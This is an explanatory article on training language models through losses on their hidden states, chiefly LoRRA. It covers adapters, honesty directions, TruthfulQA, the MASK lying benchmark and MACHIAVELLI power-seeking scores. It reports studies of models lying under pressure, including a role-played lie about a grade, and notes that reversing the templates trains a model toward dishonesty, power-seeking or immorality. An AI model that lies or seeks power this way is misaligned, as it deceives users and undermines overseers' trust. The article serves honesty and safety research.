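# Training language models with losses on their hidden states for honesty and harmlessness

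## Hidden states, adapters and losses

Safety training for a language model usually works on text. People or other models grade answers, and training changes the model's weights to make the better answers more probable. A smaller family of methods computes a training loss, called a representation-control loss, from the model's hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers it produces while processing text. Training then changes the weights to move the hidden states toward a target linked with honesty or preferred behaviour, or away from the states that accompany harmful text.

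The program began in October 2023, when *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed making hidden states the main object of study for understanding and controlling language models. Other researchers had already steered models by adding vectors to their hidden states at run time. Zou and colleagues also trained such changes into the weights, using a method they named low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA).

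### From tokens to hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual architecture, the transformer, as a series of additions. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to each vector twice:

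m = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

new x = m + FeedForward(m)

The attention block gathers information from the token's own position and earlier ones, while the feed-forward block works on one position at a time. The hidden state for a token at a given layer is the vector at that token's position after that layer, so a model with 32 layers that reads 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states. Many papers call them "activations" or "representations". After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

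Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state depends on all the text up to that point. The sentence "Paris is in France" therefore has different hidden states after an instruction to be honest than after an instruction to lie. Most of the methods for honesty rely on this difference. Hidden states also depend on layer order. A hidden state after layer 15 does not depend on the weights of later layers, so a loss computed there can only change weights at or below layer 15.

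### Output losses and adapters

An output loss depends on the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The standard output loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token in the training text. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.11 if it was 0.9. Training adds up the loss over all tokens, computes how the total changes with each weight, and shifts the weights to lower the total. This also changes the hidden states, but the loss does not specify how. If two models give the same probabilities, they have the same cross-entropy, even if their hidden states are quite different.

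Large models have billions of weights, and changing all of them is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the cheaper procedure that most of the methods in this field use. They leave a weight matrix W as it is and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x gives

h = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B. Together they form the adapter, and the dimension they share is its rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives example sizes of 4,096 × 4,096 for W and 8 for the rank. At these sizes, W holds 16,777,216 numbers and the adapter holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in W.

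Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the original. After training, they add BA into W, so the finished model runs no slower than the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, adapters cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and matched or beat full fine-tuning on the tasks tested.

Hu and colleagues worked with output losses, but the construction does not depend on the choice of loss. It is also convenient for losses on hidden states, which need the unchanged original model (the frozen model) as a reference. Since W never changes, switching the adapter off restores the frozen model, so there is no need to keep a second copy in memory.

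### Reading a concept from paired prompts

Training hidden states toward honesty first requires finding a direction that represents honesty. Zou and colleagues do this with linear artificial tomography (LAT, which is unrelated to latent adversarial training, also abbreviated LAT). They show a chat model the same statement twice, once after the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "a dishonest person" instead. They record the hidden states at the statement's tokens. Because the text at those positions is identical, any difference between the two recordings comes from the instruction. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough to find the direction.

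A toy model whose hidden states hold only two numbers shows what happens next.

| Text | Hidden state, honest instruction | Hidden state, dishonest instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Second | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

Each entry in the last column is a contrast vector, which has to be computed separately for each text. The average of the column, (2, 0), can serve as a reading vector, a single direction for the layer that stays the same for every input. To score a new hidden state for honesty, one takes its dot product with the reading vector, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A hidden state of (3, 5) scores 6, and one of (1, 5) scores 2.

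Linear artificial tomography uses principal component analysis instead of taking the average. This analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component, which becomes the reading vector. Because the analysis begins by subtracting the mean of its inputs, it would erase the shift that all pairs have in common, so Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference. In the toy example, the inputs become (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and the first component is (1, 0), the same direction as the average. The analysis does not determine which end of that line is the honest one, so they use labels to set the sign.

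The two recipes can give different directions. For example, four pairs might have the differences (1, 3), (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), the shift that every pair shares. If we flip the sign of every other difference, the first principal component is (0, 1), because the second number varies far more than the first. The reading vector then points along something unrelated to the instruction. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies seven papers that compared ways of computing such a direction. The mean difference performed best in six of them, and principal component analysis tended to do worse.

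Zou and colleagues obtained a reading vector for honesty that distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. This was an easy test because the instructions were of the same kind as those used to produce the vector. They also tested scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, and the scores differed visibly between truthful and lying answers. But the score also rose at phrases where the model only discussed lying, such as whether a claimed grade would look suspicious. The direction seems to track dishonesty as a subject as well as an act, so a training method that pushes hidden states along it may well affect both.

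### The general form of the losses

Let h(l,t) be the frozen model's hidden state at layer l and token t, and h′(l,t) the hidden state of the model in training. Most of the losses fit the pattern

Loss = Σ D( h′(l,t), g(l,t) ) + λ Σ ‖ h′(l,t) − h(l,t) ‖

In the first sum, g is the target and D is a measure of distance. The sum runs over chosen tokens, often only those of the answer, and over the target layers, which are the layers whose hidden states enter the loss. The second sum, weighted by λ, is the retain loss. It runs over ordinary text, where the model should stay as it was.

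For honesty, the target is usually the frozen model's hidden state plus a push. If that hidden state is (2, 2) for some token, the contrast vector for the text is (2, 1) and the push has strength 1, the target is (4, 3). The adapter starts at zero, so the trained model's hidden state also starts at (2, 2), and the initial distance to the target is the length of the push, √5 (about 2.24). If training moves the hidden state to (3.5, 2.5), the distance falls to 0.71. With the reading vector (2, 0) instead of the contrast vector, the target would be (4, 2), and every token in every text would get the same push. The retain loss starts at exactly zero and grows as the model drifts from the frozen model on ordinary text.

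LoRRA uses only the first sum. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses both to train against harmful output. It applies the first to harmful text and the second to a separate dataset of text on which the model should keep its behaviour. The first term measures how closely the new hidden state's direction matches the old one's on harmful text. Training reduces this similarity to zero without moving the hidden state towards a specific target.

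The model does not need to generate text during this training. It processes existing text, the loss compares vectors, and the optimizer updates the weights. Researchers have to measure afterwards whether the model's answers are more honest or less harmful.

### Truthful and honest

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if its statements are always or nearly always true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system can have either property without the other.

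*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123 and answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. The paper attributes such errors to poor learning of multiplication. The answer is untruthful, but there is no sign that the model had a better one and withheld it.

Zou and colleagues demonstrated a failure of honesty by prompting a model to play a student who had a D− and had secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook. The student now had to tell the teacher the grade. When the user added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model answered that it would claim a B+ and remarked that this was a lie. Although this was role-play, ignorance cannot explain the falsehood, because the true grade was in the prompt.

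The word "believes" is awkward because, according to *Truthful AI*, it is unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to a system like GPT-3. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A lie is then a statement that contradicts this belief and is meant to convince someone. The definition leaves open whether models believe anything in the human sense, but it lets researchers measure honesty without looking at hidden states.

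### What the two common scores measure

TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, contains 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Each question is written to elicit a false answer that people often repeat. For example, GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis. The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. An answer of "No comment" counts as truthful, so Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately.

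Work on hidden states mostly uses a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA known as MC1. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that each MC1 question has one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, and that the original scoring checks whether the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. The same post recommends a newer version with only two choices. Both versions test for truth, and a model can fail them through ignorance as well as dishonesty.

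In the 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues argue that language models often give a wrong answer even when they represent the right one internally. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 29.9% on MC1 with the standard method, and 69.8% when they ranked the answers by a truthfulness direction in its hidden states. This gap somewhat overstates the case, because asking the model in words how truthful each answer was already gave 59.2%. Much of the improvement therefore came from having the model judge answers instead of predicting them, and using the hidden states added about ten points. Still, a representation-control loss for honesty needs information that is present inside the model but missing from its answers.

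Papers usually measure harmlessness by the attack success rate. An attacker sends prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, a judge marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker, and the rate is the share of successes. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test suite, uses a trained classifier as the judge. Other papers search each response for refusal phrases or ask a language model to judge it.

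An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge used to score the responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges over identical responses from two Llama models. For one attack, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and the model, while a human annotator put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%. Two of the judges disagreed on which model was safer. The threshold for success also affected the result. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did. All eight judges nevertheless rated a second attack, which deletes a direction linked with refusal from the hidden states, as more successful than the first by 58 to 91 percentage points. A drop from 80%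 to 5% within one paper is therefore probably real, but a difference between 3% in one paper and 6% in another may be due only to the judge.

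## Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA)

LoRRA trains an adapter that shifts a model's hidden states toward honesty, or toward another trait that a prompt can describe. Zou and colleagues developed it to save computation. They had found that steering with contrast vectors worked much better than steering with a reading vector. But a contrast vector depends on the input, so the model has to process every new input under two extra prompts, which more than tripled the computation needed to run it. LoRRA computes contrast vectors only during a short training run. Afterwards the adapter merges into the weights, and the finished model no longer needs them.

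### Three versions of each text

Training starts from ordinary instruction data, in which each question or request is paired with an answer. LoRRA puts each pair into three templates: a neutral one, a positive one that asks for the desired trait, and a negative one that asks for its opposite. In the honesty experiment, the positive template added "Give a truthful answer" after the question, and the negative template added "Give an untruthful answer". A made-up pair with the answer "The capital of France is Paris" would look like this:

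| Template | User's message |
|---|---|
| Neutral | What is the capital of France? |
| Positive | What is the capital of France? Give a truthful answer. |
| Negative | What is the capital of France? Give an untruthful answer. |

The same answer follows in all three cases, so in the negative version a true answer follows a request for a false one. The method therefore needs no examples of lies.

A true sentence can show how a model represents lying because the hidden state at each token also serves to predict the next one. After the words "The capital of France is", a model with the negative instruction should give more probability to some other city, even though the text continues with "Paris". *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which describes a later honesty method built on similar pairs, argues that if two prompts would lead to different continuations, the difference between their hidden states must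 already contain the information that separates them.

The added instruction comes after the question, so the question's tokens have identical hidden states in all three versions. The differences begin at the instruction and continue through the answer.

### The algorithm line by line

Zou and colleagues present LoRRA as a short algorithm. Line 1 sets the loss to zero, and line 2 attaches a new adapter to the original model at chosen layers. Lines 3 and 4 loop over passes through the dataset and over its question-answer pairs. Line 5 draws a positive and a negative template at random from a list, since the method allows several wordings of the same contrast. Lines 6 to 8 build the neutral, positive and negative texts.

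Line 9 opens a loop over the target layers. For each of them, line 10 runs the positive and negative texts through the frozen model and subtracts the resulting hidden states to get the contrast vector:

v = h⁺ − h⁻

Line 11 runs the neutral text through the model with its adapter, which gives the hidden state in training, h′. Line 12 runs the same neutral text through the frozen model, which gives h, and computes the target:

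g = h + αv + β × (reading vector)

The numbers α and β set the strength of the two pushes. Line 13 creates a mask m, which is 0 at every position before the answer and 1 from there on. Line 14 adds the masked distance between the hidden state and its target to the loss:

Loss = Σ ‖ m (h′ − g) ‖

The bars denote the Euclidean (L2) norm, and the sum is over target layers and texts. The printed algorithm ends after computing the loss. In practice, an optimizer then updates the adapter after each batch of texts.

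Only h′ depends on the adapter. The other three hidden states come from the frozen model, so the optimizer cannot lower the loss by changing the target. Each text needs four forward passes, but only the one through the adapted model needs a backward pass.

The mask is necessary because the three versions differ in length before the answer begins, so the tenth token of one may have no counterpart in another. From the first token of the answer onward, the versions match word for word, so subtracting their hidden states makes sense.

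The reading vector in line 12 is optional. Zou and colleagues set β to 0 in the honesty experiment, so only contrast vectors entered the target, and every answer token had its own target, which depended on the text around it. The survey by Wehner and colleagues instead describes LoRRA as taking the first principal component of the differences and training the adapter to reproduce the effect of adding that vector. The algorithm permits this when α is 0 and β is positive, but the published honesty scores do not come from that setting.

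### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state holds only two numbers, and the frozen model gives these values for one token of an answer.

| Version of the text | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Neutral | (3, 4) |
| Positive (honest) | (3.3, 4) |
| Negative (dishonest) | (3.1, 4) |

The contrast vector is (3.3, 4) − (3.1, 4) = (0.2, 0). With α = 5 and β = 0, the target is

g = (3, 4) + 5 × (0.2, 0) = (4, 4)

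A new adapter has no effect, so h′ starts at (3, 4) and the loss starts at 1. As *Leaking LoRa* (2025) describes, one of the adapter's two matrices starts at zero and the other starts with random numbers. If both started at zero, neither would receive a gradient and the adapter could not train.

For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to h′ is (h′ − g) / ‖h′ − g‖, which is (−1, 0) at the start. The optimizer moves against the gradient, so it pushes the first number up and does not push the second. Because the loss is a distance, not a squared distance, the gradient has length 1 however far away the target is, so the pull is as strong when the hidden state is 0.1 away as it was at the start.

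Suppose training moves h′ to (3.6, 4.3). The first number is closer to its target, but the second has drifted, and the loss is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. If the second number had stayed at 4, the loss would be 0.4. The loss therefore also penalizes changes in directions where the contrast vector is zero. LoRRA has no separate retain loss, so this penalty is the only protection for the model's other behaviour, and it covers only the answers in the training text.

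The target lies well beyond the honest hidden state. The truthful instruction moved the first number from 3 to 3.3, whereas LoRRA trains it toward 4, more than three times as far. In this example, the dishonest instruction also raised the first number, by 0.1. This shared shift could come simply from adding an extra sentence, and the subtraction removes it.

LoRRA does more than train a model to act as though someone had asked it to be truthful. This probably matters, because Zou and colleagues found that asking the model to be more truthful did not raise its standard TruthfulQA accuracy. An adapter that only reproduced the effect of asking might not have helped either.

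Swapping the positive and negative templates changes the contrast vector to (−0.2, 0) and the target to (2, 4), so training pushes the model away from honesty.

### Strength, noise and several layers

Contrast vectors are small, so a multiplier of 5 is less drastic than it looks. In the example, the contrast vector has a length of 0.2, roughly 4% of the honest hidden state's length of about 5.2. *AntiPaSTO* estimates that its own paired hidden states are about 95% shared, using prompts that differ by one word. With α = 1, LoRRA would target only a slight change.

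The multiplier also enlarges errors. *AntiPaSTO* describes raw differences between paired hidden states as noisy, citing token position effects, normalization effects and differences in meaning unrelated to the concept. If the honest hidden state in the example were (3.3, 4.1), with the extra 0.1 due to noise, the target would become (4, 4.5) and the error would grow to 0.5, half the size of the intended push.

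Some of this noise should cancel out, because the same small adapter is trained on every text and cannot easily fit the quirks of each one, but an error that recurs in every text would remain. For example, if "untruthful" takes up more tokens than "truthful", every answer starts slightly later in the negative version, and the contrast vectors may partly reflect that shift.

Another difficulty with using several target layers is that a change at one layer, such as layer 12, is usually still present at a later one, such as layer 14. In their work on steering, Zou and colleagues warn that such changes can spoil contrast vectors computed in advance for later layers. To avoid this, they modify the earliest target layer first, then compute the contrast vector for the next one, and so on up through the model.

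LoRRA computes its contrast vectors from the frozen model, and its loss compares the total shift at each layer with the target shift. Suppose the target is (1, 0) at both layer 12 and layer 14, and the adapter has already produced it at layer 12. If the layers in between pass the shift on unchanged, the loss at layer 14 is already zero. Adding (1, 0) at both layers during a run would instead give a shift of (2, 0) at layer 14.

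### The honesty experiment

Zou and colleagues applied the method to the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight models of 2023, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training text | Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset |
| Strengths | α = 5, β = 0 |
| Adapter rank | 8 |
| Weights with adapters | Query and value matrices of the attention blocks |
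| Layers with adapters, 7B | 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 |
| Layers with adapters, 13B | Every third layer from 10 to 37 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, constant |
| Batch size | 16 |
| Training length | 40 to 80 steps |
| Choice of checkpoint | Best score on the ARC-Easy validation set |

In an attention block, the query matrix helps determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. The adapters could change both matrices but not the feed-forward blocks. The smaller model had adapters only up to layer 18 because its later layers proved unstable.

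The algorithm lists the layers with adapters and the target layers separately. The appendix with the honesty settings gives only the layers with adapters. Ren and colleagues, who reran LoRRA in 2025, say the adapters are in earlier layers and the targets in later ones. This lets every target layer influence the whole adapter.

The training was very small by the standards of language models. It used rank-8 adapters for the query and value matrices in each of five layers. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, these matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks. The adapters therefore hold 655,360 numbers in all, or roughly one for every 10,000 weights in the model. Training used between 640 and 1,280 texts, at 16 per step.

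The researchers chose Alpaca as training data because it is very different from TruthfulQA, so nothing about the test questions could leak into training. The loss needs no true or false labels, since the templates supply the contrast. However, the researchers chose among checkpoints by their accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and this step uses labels, so the whole procedure is not quite unsupervised.

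### Results on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues scored each answer in MC1 by summing the log probabilities of its tokens. LoRRA raised accuracy by more than 11 percentage points in both models. The last column shows the same models' accuracy without LoRRA when the researchers ranked the answers by a truthfulness direction in the hidden states. It gives a range because they derived the direction from three different sets of examples.

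| Llama 2 chat model | Original | With LoRRA | Gain | Ranking by hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 42.3% | 11.3 | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 11.6 | 49.6–54.2% |

The gains amount to about 92 and 95 more correct answers on the 817 questions. A score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.7 points on a test of this size, so the gains are unlikely to be due to a lucky set of questions. However, the paper reports only one LoRRA score per model, so it doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs.

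The 18.1-point improvement on TruthfulQA reported in the paper's introduction came from steering with contrast vectors, not from LoRRA. Steering raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9% to 54.0%.

Zou and colleagues attribute the low original scores to dishonesty, which would explain the gap between the models' answers and the ranking by hidden states. LoRRA closed 40% to 47% of the gap in the smaller model and 63% to 85% in the larger one, depending on which of the three sets is used for comparison.

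The scores fit this account, but they also fit others. During training of the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy also rose on a group of ordinary question sets (ARC-Easy, the harder ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA). These mostly test science and common knowledge and are not written to provoke popular misconceptions, so the improvement is hard to describe as the model lying less. The push toward "truthful" may make correct answers more probable in general, by shifting the model from predicting what people tend to write to predicting what a careful person would write. Part of the improvement on ARC-Easy could also come from using that set to choose the checkpoint.

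When Zou and colleagues asked the larger model in words how truthful each answer was, without any additional training, it scored 50.3%, slightly above the 47.5% it reached with LoRRA. The smaller model scored only 32.2% this way, ten points below its LoRRA result. So LoRRA improved the larger model's ordinary answers, but it did not bring out more of that model's knowledge than a well-chosen question could.

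The experiment also lacks a useful control. The paper compares several steering methods, but not an adapter trained in the same way toward a random vector of the same length. This would test whether the scores changed for less specific reasons, since any training on instruction data or any push on the hidden states might change TruthfulQA scores somewhat.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) includes this control for a related technique, representation misdirection, which trains a model's hidden states toward a chosen vector and is mainly used to make models lose knowledge. With a truth vector, average accuracy on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA rose by 6.6 points in both Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. With a random vector, it rose by only 0.1 and 0.4 points, so the vector's direction evidently mattered. But the truth vector came from a probe (a simple classifier) trained on half of TruthfulQA's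 questions, and the test used the other half. This is an easier transfer than the one from Alpaca, and the gains from the two techniques are not directly comparable.

### Power and immorality in text games

Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA to change how models act. They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games by Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023). The model reads a scene, picks an action, and earns reward for reaching the game's goals. The benchmark also scores how much power the model's character gains and how immoral its actions are, and lower is better for both.

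The researchers again trained on Alpaca with the settings from the honesty experiment, changing only the templates. One template asked the model to "Pretend you're in a game playing a highly power-seeking and immoral character", and the other asked for a "power-aversive and moral" character. They trained each model in both directions and ran it on 30 test games with the prompts Pan and colleagues had used for their baselines.

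| Model and direction of training | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, toward power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B, original | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B, away from power and immorality | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B, toward power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B, original | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B, away from power and immorality | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

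Training away from power and immorality lowered both scores in both models. The power score fell by 5.8% in the smaller model and 5.2% in the larger one, and the immorality score fell by 6.7% and 4.3%, respectively. These reductions are modest, but they came with little loss of reward, which fell by 0.1 points in the smaller model and rose by 1.1 in the larger one.

Training in the opposite direction gave uneven results. The smaller model's immorality score rose by 9.8 points, but its power score rose by only 1.8 and its reward fell by 2.7. The larger model hardly changed, with its power score rising by 0.1 and its immorality score by 1.0. Zou and colleagues describe a clear pattern, and all eight changes in power and immorality were in the intended direction. But they don't report how much scores varied between games, and with 30 games a difference of 0.1 is almost certainly within that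 variation. The evidence that training can reduce these tendencies is considerably better than the evidence that it can increase them.

The more immoral version of the smaller model earned less reward, which is surprising because one might expect ruthless play to help in games like these. The adapter may have damaged the model's play in general, or it may have made the model choose villainous actions even when they did not help, but average scores are not enough to tell which.

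Each template also asked for a character who was either both power-seeking and immoral or neither, so the contrast vectors combined the two differences. The experiment therefore does not show whether LoRRA could make a model less power-seeking without changing its moral choices. Because the templates mentioned playing a character in a game, they were closer to the test than the honesty templates were to TruthfulQA. Still, a contrast measured on Alpaca's everyday requests and answers changed choices in multi-step games.

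### Tests on newer models

All these results are from 2023 and concern models of that year. No one appears to have published a repeat of LoRRA's TruthfulQA or MACHIAVELLI experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026.

Wehner and colleagues list two later methods, both from 2024, that also train adapters to change hidden states. One trains the adapter to match hidden states that have already been optimally steered. The other trains a second network to detect whether hidden states fit the desired concept, and trains the adapter to produce states that this network classifies as fitting. Researchers working on human preferences have also used LoRRA as a baseline. Recent studies often use old models. *Beyond Forgetting*, for example, uses Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023.

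Researchers have studied honesty by steering the hidden states of somewhat newer models, such as Llama 3.3 70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), so it is plausible that newer models still have directions LoRRA could use. It is unclear whether an adapter trained for 80 steps could learn the same change, or whether α = 5 would still be a sensible strength.

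Repeating the TruthfulQA test might also be less informative today. Ren and colleagues note that larger models at first did worse on this benchmark because they repeated more misconceptions, but that scores now rise with scale. A current model may therefore have little room for an 11-point gain, and part of any gain could again reflect accuracy rather than honesty. When Ren and colleagues reran LoRRA in 2025, they used the same two sizes of Llama 2 but replaced TruthfulQA with a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

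## Testing LoRRA on lies told under pressure

A higher TruthfulQA score shows more honesty only if the model's hidden states already encoded the right answers and the model was failing to give them. Zou and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was largely the case, because choosing answers with a direction in the hidden states gave the true answer more often than choosing them by the model's output probabilities. On this view, LoRRA raised the score by making the model more honest.

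### From hidden states to dishonesty

The comparison behind this argument is uneven because the two scores measure different things. The output score, a sum of log probabilities, measures how likely the model is to write the exact text of an answer, and every extra token lowers it. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each scores −2.8, while one of eight tokens with a probability of 0.6 each scores −4.1. The shorter answer scores higher even though each of its tokens is less likely. For the hidden-state score, the researchers first prompt the model to consider how truthful an answer is.

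The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did about as well when it gave that judgement in words, so there is little evidence that it had knowledge it didn't express. The 7-billion-parameter model is better evidence for hidden knowledge, because its judgements in words were far less accurate than those read from its hidden states.

Still, a direction can separate true from false statements without affecting what the model does. Zou and colleagues found a similar case when they looked for a direction that tracks how pleasant a situation is. The direction that classified situations best, found with logistic regression, had almost no effect on the model's text when they strengthened or suppressed it.

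They do have causal evidence for honesty. Adding an honesty vector made a model name the world's highest mountain correctly despite a prompt to lie, and subtracting the vector made an honest model lie. But this vector came from instructions to be honest or dishonest, so it is a different direction from the ones that ranked TruthfulQA answers, which came from sample questions with answers.

It is also unclear whether representing something as true amounts to believing it. Ren and colleagues argue that a belief guides a model's answers across many contexts. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also tell a traveller who wants to reach the capital to go to Paris. They cite evidence that models have such states. For example, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello keeps an internal record of the board.

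By this standard, the smaller Llama model did not clearly believe the right answers on TruthfulQA. It did badly both at predicting answers and at judging them in words, and researchers found the information about which answers were right only by reading its hidden states. A model that had only learned how well-informed people write might have similar hidden states, since such people mostly write true things.

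Dishonesty also requires an intention to mislead, and the probability a model gives to a sentence in a multiple-choice test is hardly a statement to anyone. So the gap between hidden states and outputs is compatible with dishonesty but doesn't establish it.

### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA's answer choices

Many wrong options in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice format are paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker can often find the right answer by looking for the odd one out. For example, if the options are "You will get arthritis", "Your joints will become arthritic", "You will develop arthritis" and "Nothing in particular happens", the last is the best guess even without seeing the question. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden. A working version got about two thirds right.

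This flaw probably did not produce LoRRA's gains, because Zou and colleagues scored each answer separately. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that a model can look for the odd one out only if it sees all the options together.

In that January 2025 post, two of TruthfulQA's original authors and a colleague introduced the two-choice version, whose answers match in format and length where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version. They took this as a sign that the extra options had not been giving models useful clues, so past results are likely valid. The inference is rather weak, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and about 20% with around five.

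The new version has shortcuts too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the answer choices from half of the questions, without showing it the questions. It chose correctly 83% of the time on the other half, so the wording of true answers evidently differs from that of false ones. Ordinary models may not exploit this difference, since this one was trained to find it. But pushing a model toward "truthful" could raise its score by favouring a cautious style, and the LoRRA experiment has no control for that.

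### How MASK separates a lie from an error

Ren and colleagues built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), released in March 2025, to measure lying directly. It contains 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

The test first pressures the model with a human-written prompt that puts it in a realistic situation where a false statement would serve some goal. Different prompts lead the model to misreport a well-known fact, hide a fact stated in its instructions, stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that order the model to lie, are obviously fictional, or claim new evidence that might change what the model believes.

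The test then asks about the same proposition three times in a neutral setting. For yes-or-no propositions it adds two indirect questions, to check that the answers fit together. If they conflict, the model counts as having no belief. Where the prompt itself supplies the relevant fact, this step is unnecessary. Another language model reads all the responses and extracts the position that each one takes, and a program compares the positions. For the poverty example, the possible results are:

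| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Honesty result | Belief accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | No |
| Above 5% | No clear position | Evasion | Yes |
| Inconsistent | Any | No belief | Not applicable |

In the third row, the model honestly states something false that it believes, which would count as a failure on TruthfulQA. In the fourth, it lies by stating something true that it believes is false, which would count as a success.

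The main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it as much as honest answers do. This inflates the scores of weak models. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters lied on only 13.1% of examples, but it was explicitly honest on just 13.9%, because it mostly had no stable belief or took no clear position.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). The score fell partly because larger models have more beliefs to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief, the honesty score's correlation with computing power weakened but stayed negative.

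Two checks support the measurements. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated results 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, after removing the pressure, whether its earlier answers had been lies. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of clear cases.

It is more debatable whether every such statement is a lie. MASK relies on the scenario to create an intention to mislead and does not test whether the model has one. If a user asks for a social media post arguing that the Earth is flat, a model that writes it contradicts its belief, but one could describe the model as a ghostwriter following instructions. Ren and colleagues include such cases because the text could deceive other readers.

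MASK also measures a model's tendency to lie rather than its ability to deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran MASK on 12 models that process images as well as text, and compared their honesty scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model.

### LoRRA against a one-sentence instruction

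Ren and colleagues tried to make the Llama 2 chat models more honest on MASK with LoRRA and, separately, with an extra system prompt that asked the model to respond honestly and truthfully. The first three columns below come from the paper. The last two are the original lie rates minus the gains, assuming that the experiment started from the rates in the paper's full results.

| Model | Original lie rate | Gain from LoRRA | Gain from prompt | Lie rate with LoRRA | Lie rate with prompt |
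|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.5% | 6.6 points | 12.2 points | 14.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.7% | 13.1 points | 8.8 points | 11.6% | 15.9% |

LoRRA removed about 31% of the smaller model's lies and 53% of the larger one's. With 1,500 examples, each lie rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so sampling error is unlikely to explain any of these gains. As with TruthfulQA, however, there is only one LoRRA result per model.

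Ren and colleagues conclude that neither method fully prevents lying, and add that representation engineering may need better methods before it can control lying reliably. The rates are also for a single attempt per prompt. Without intervention, the smaller model lied at least once in ten attempts on 38.2% of examples. LoRRA might leave considerably more lies under that stricter test, but the paper doesn't report LoRRA results for it.

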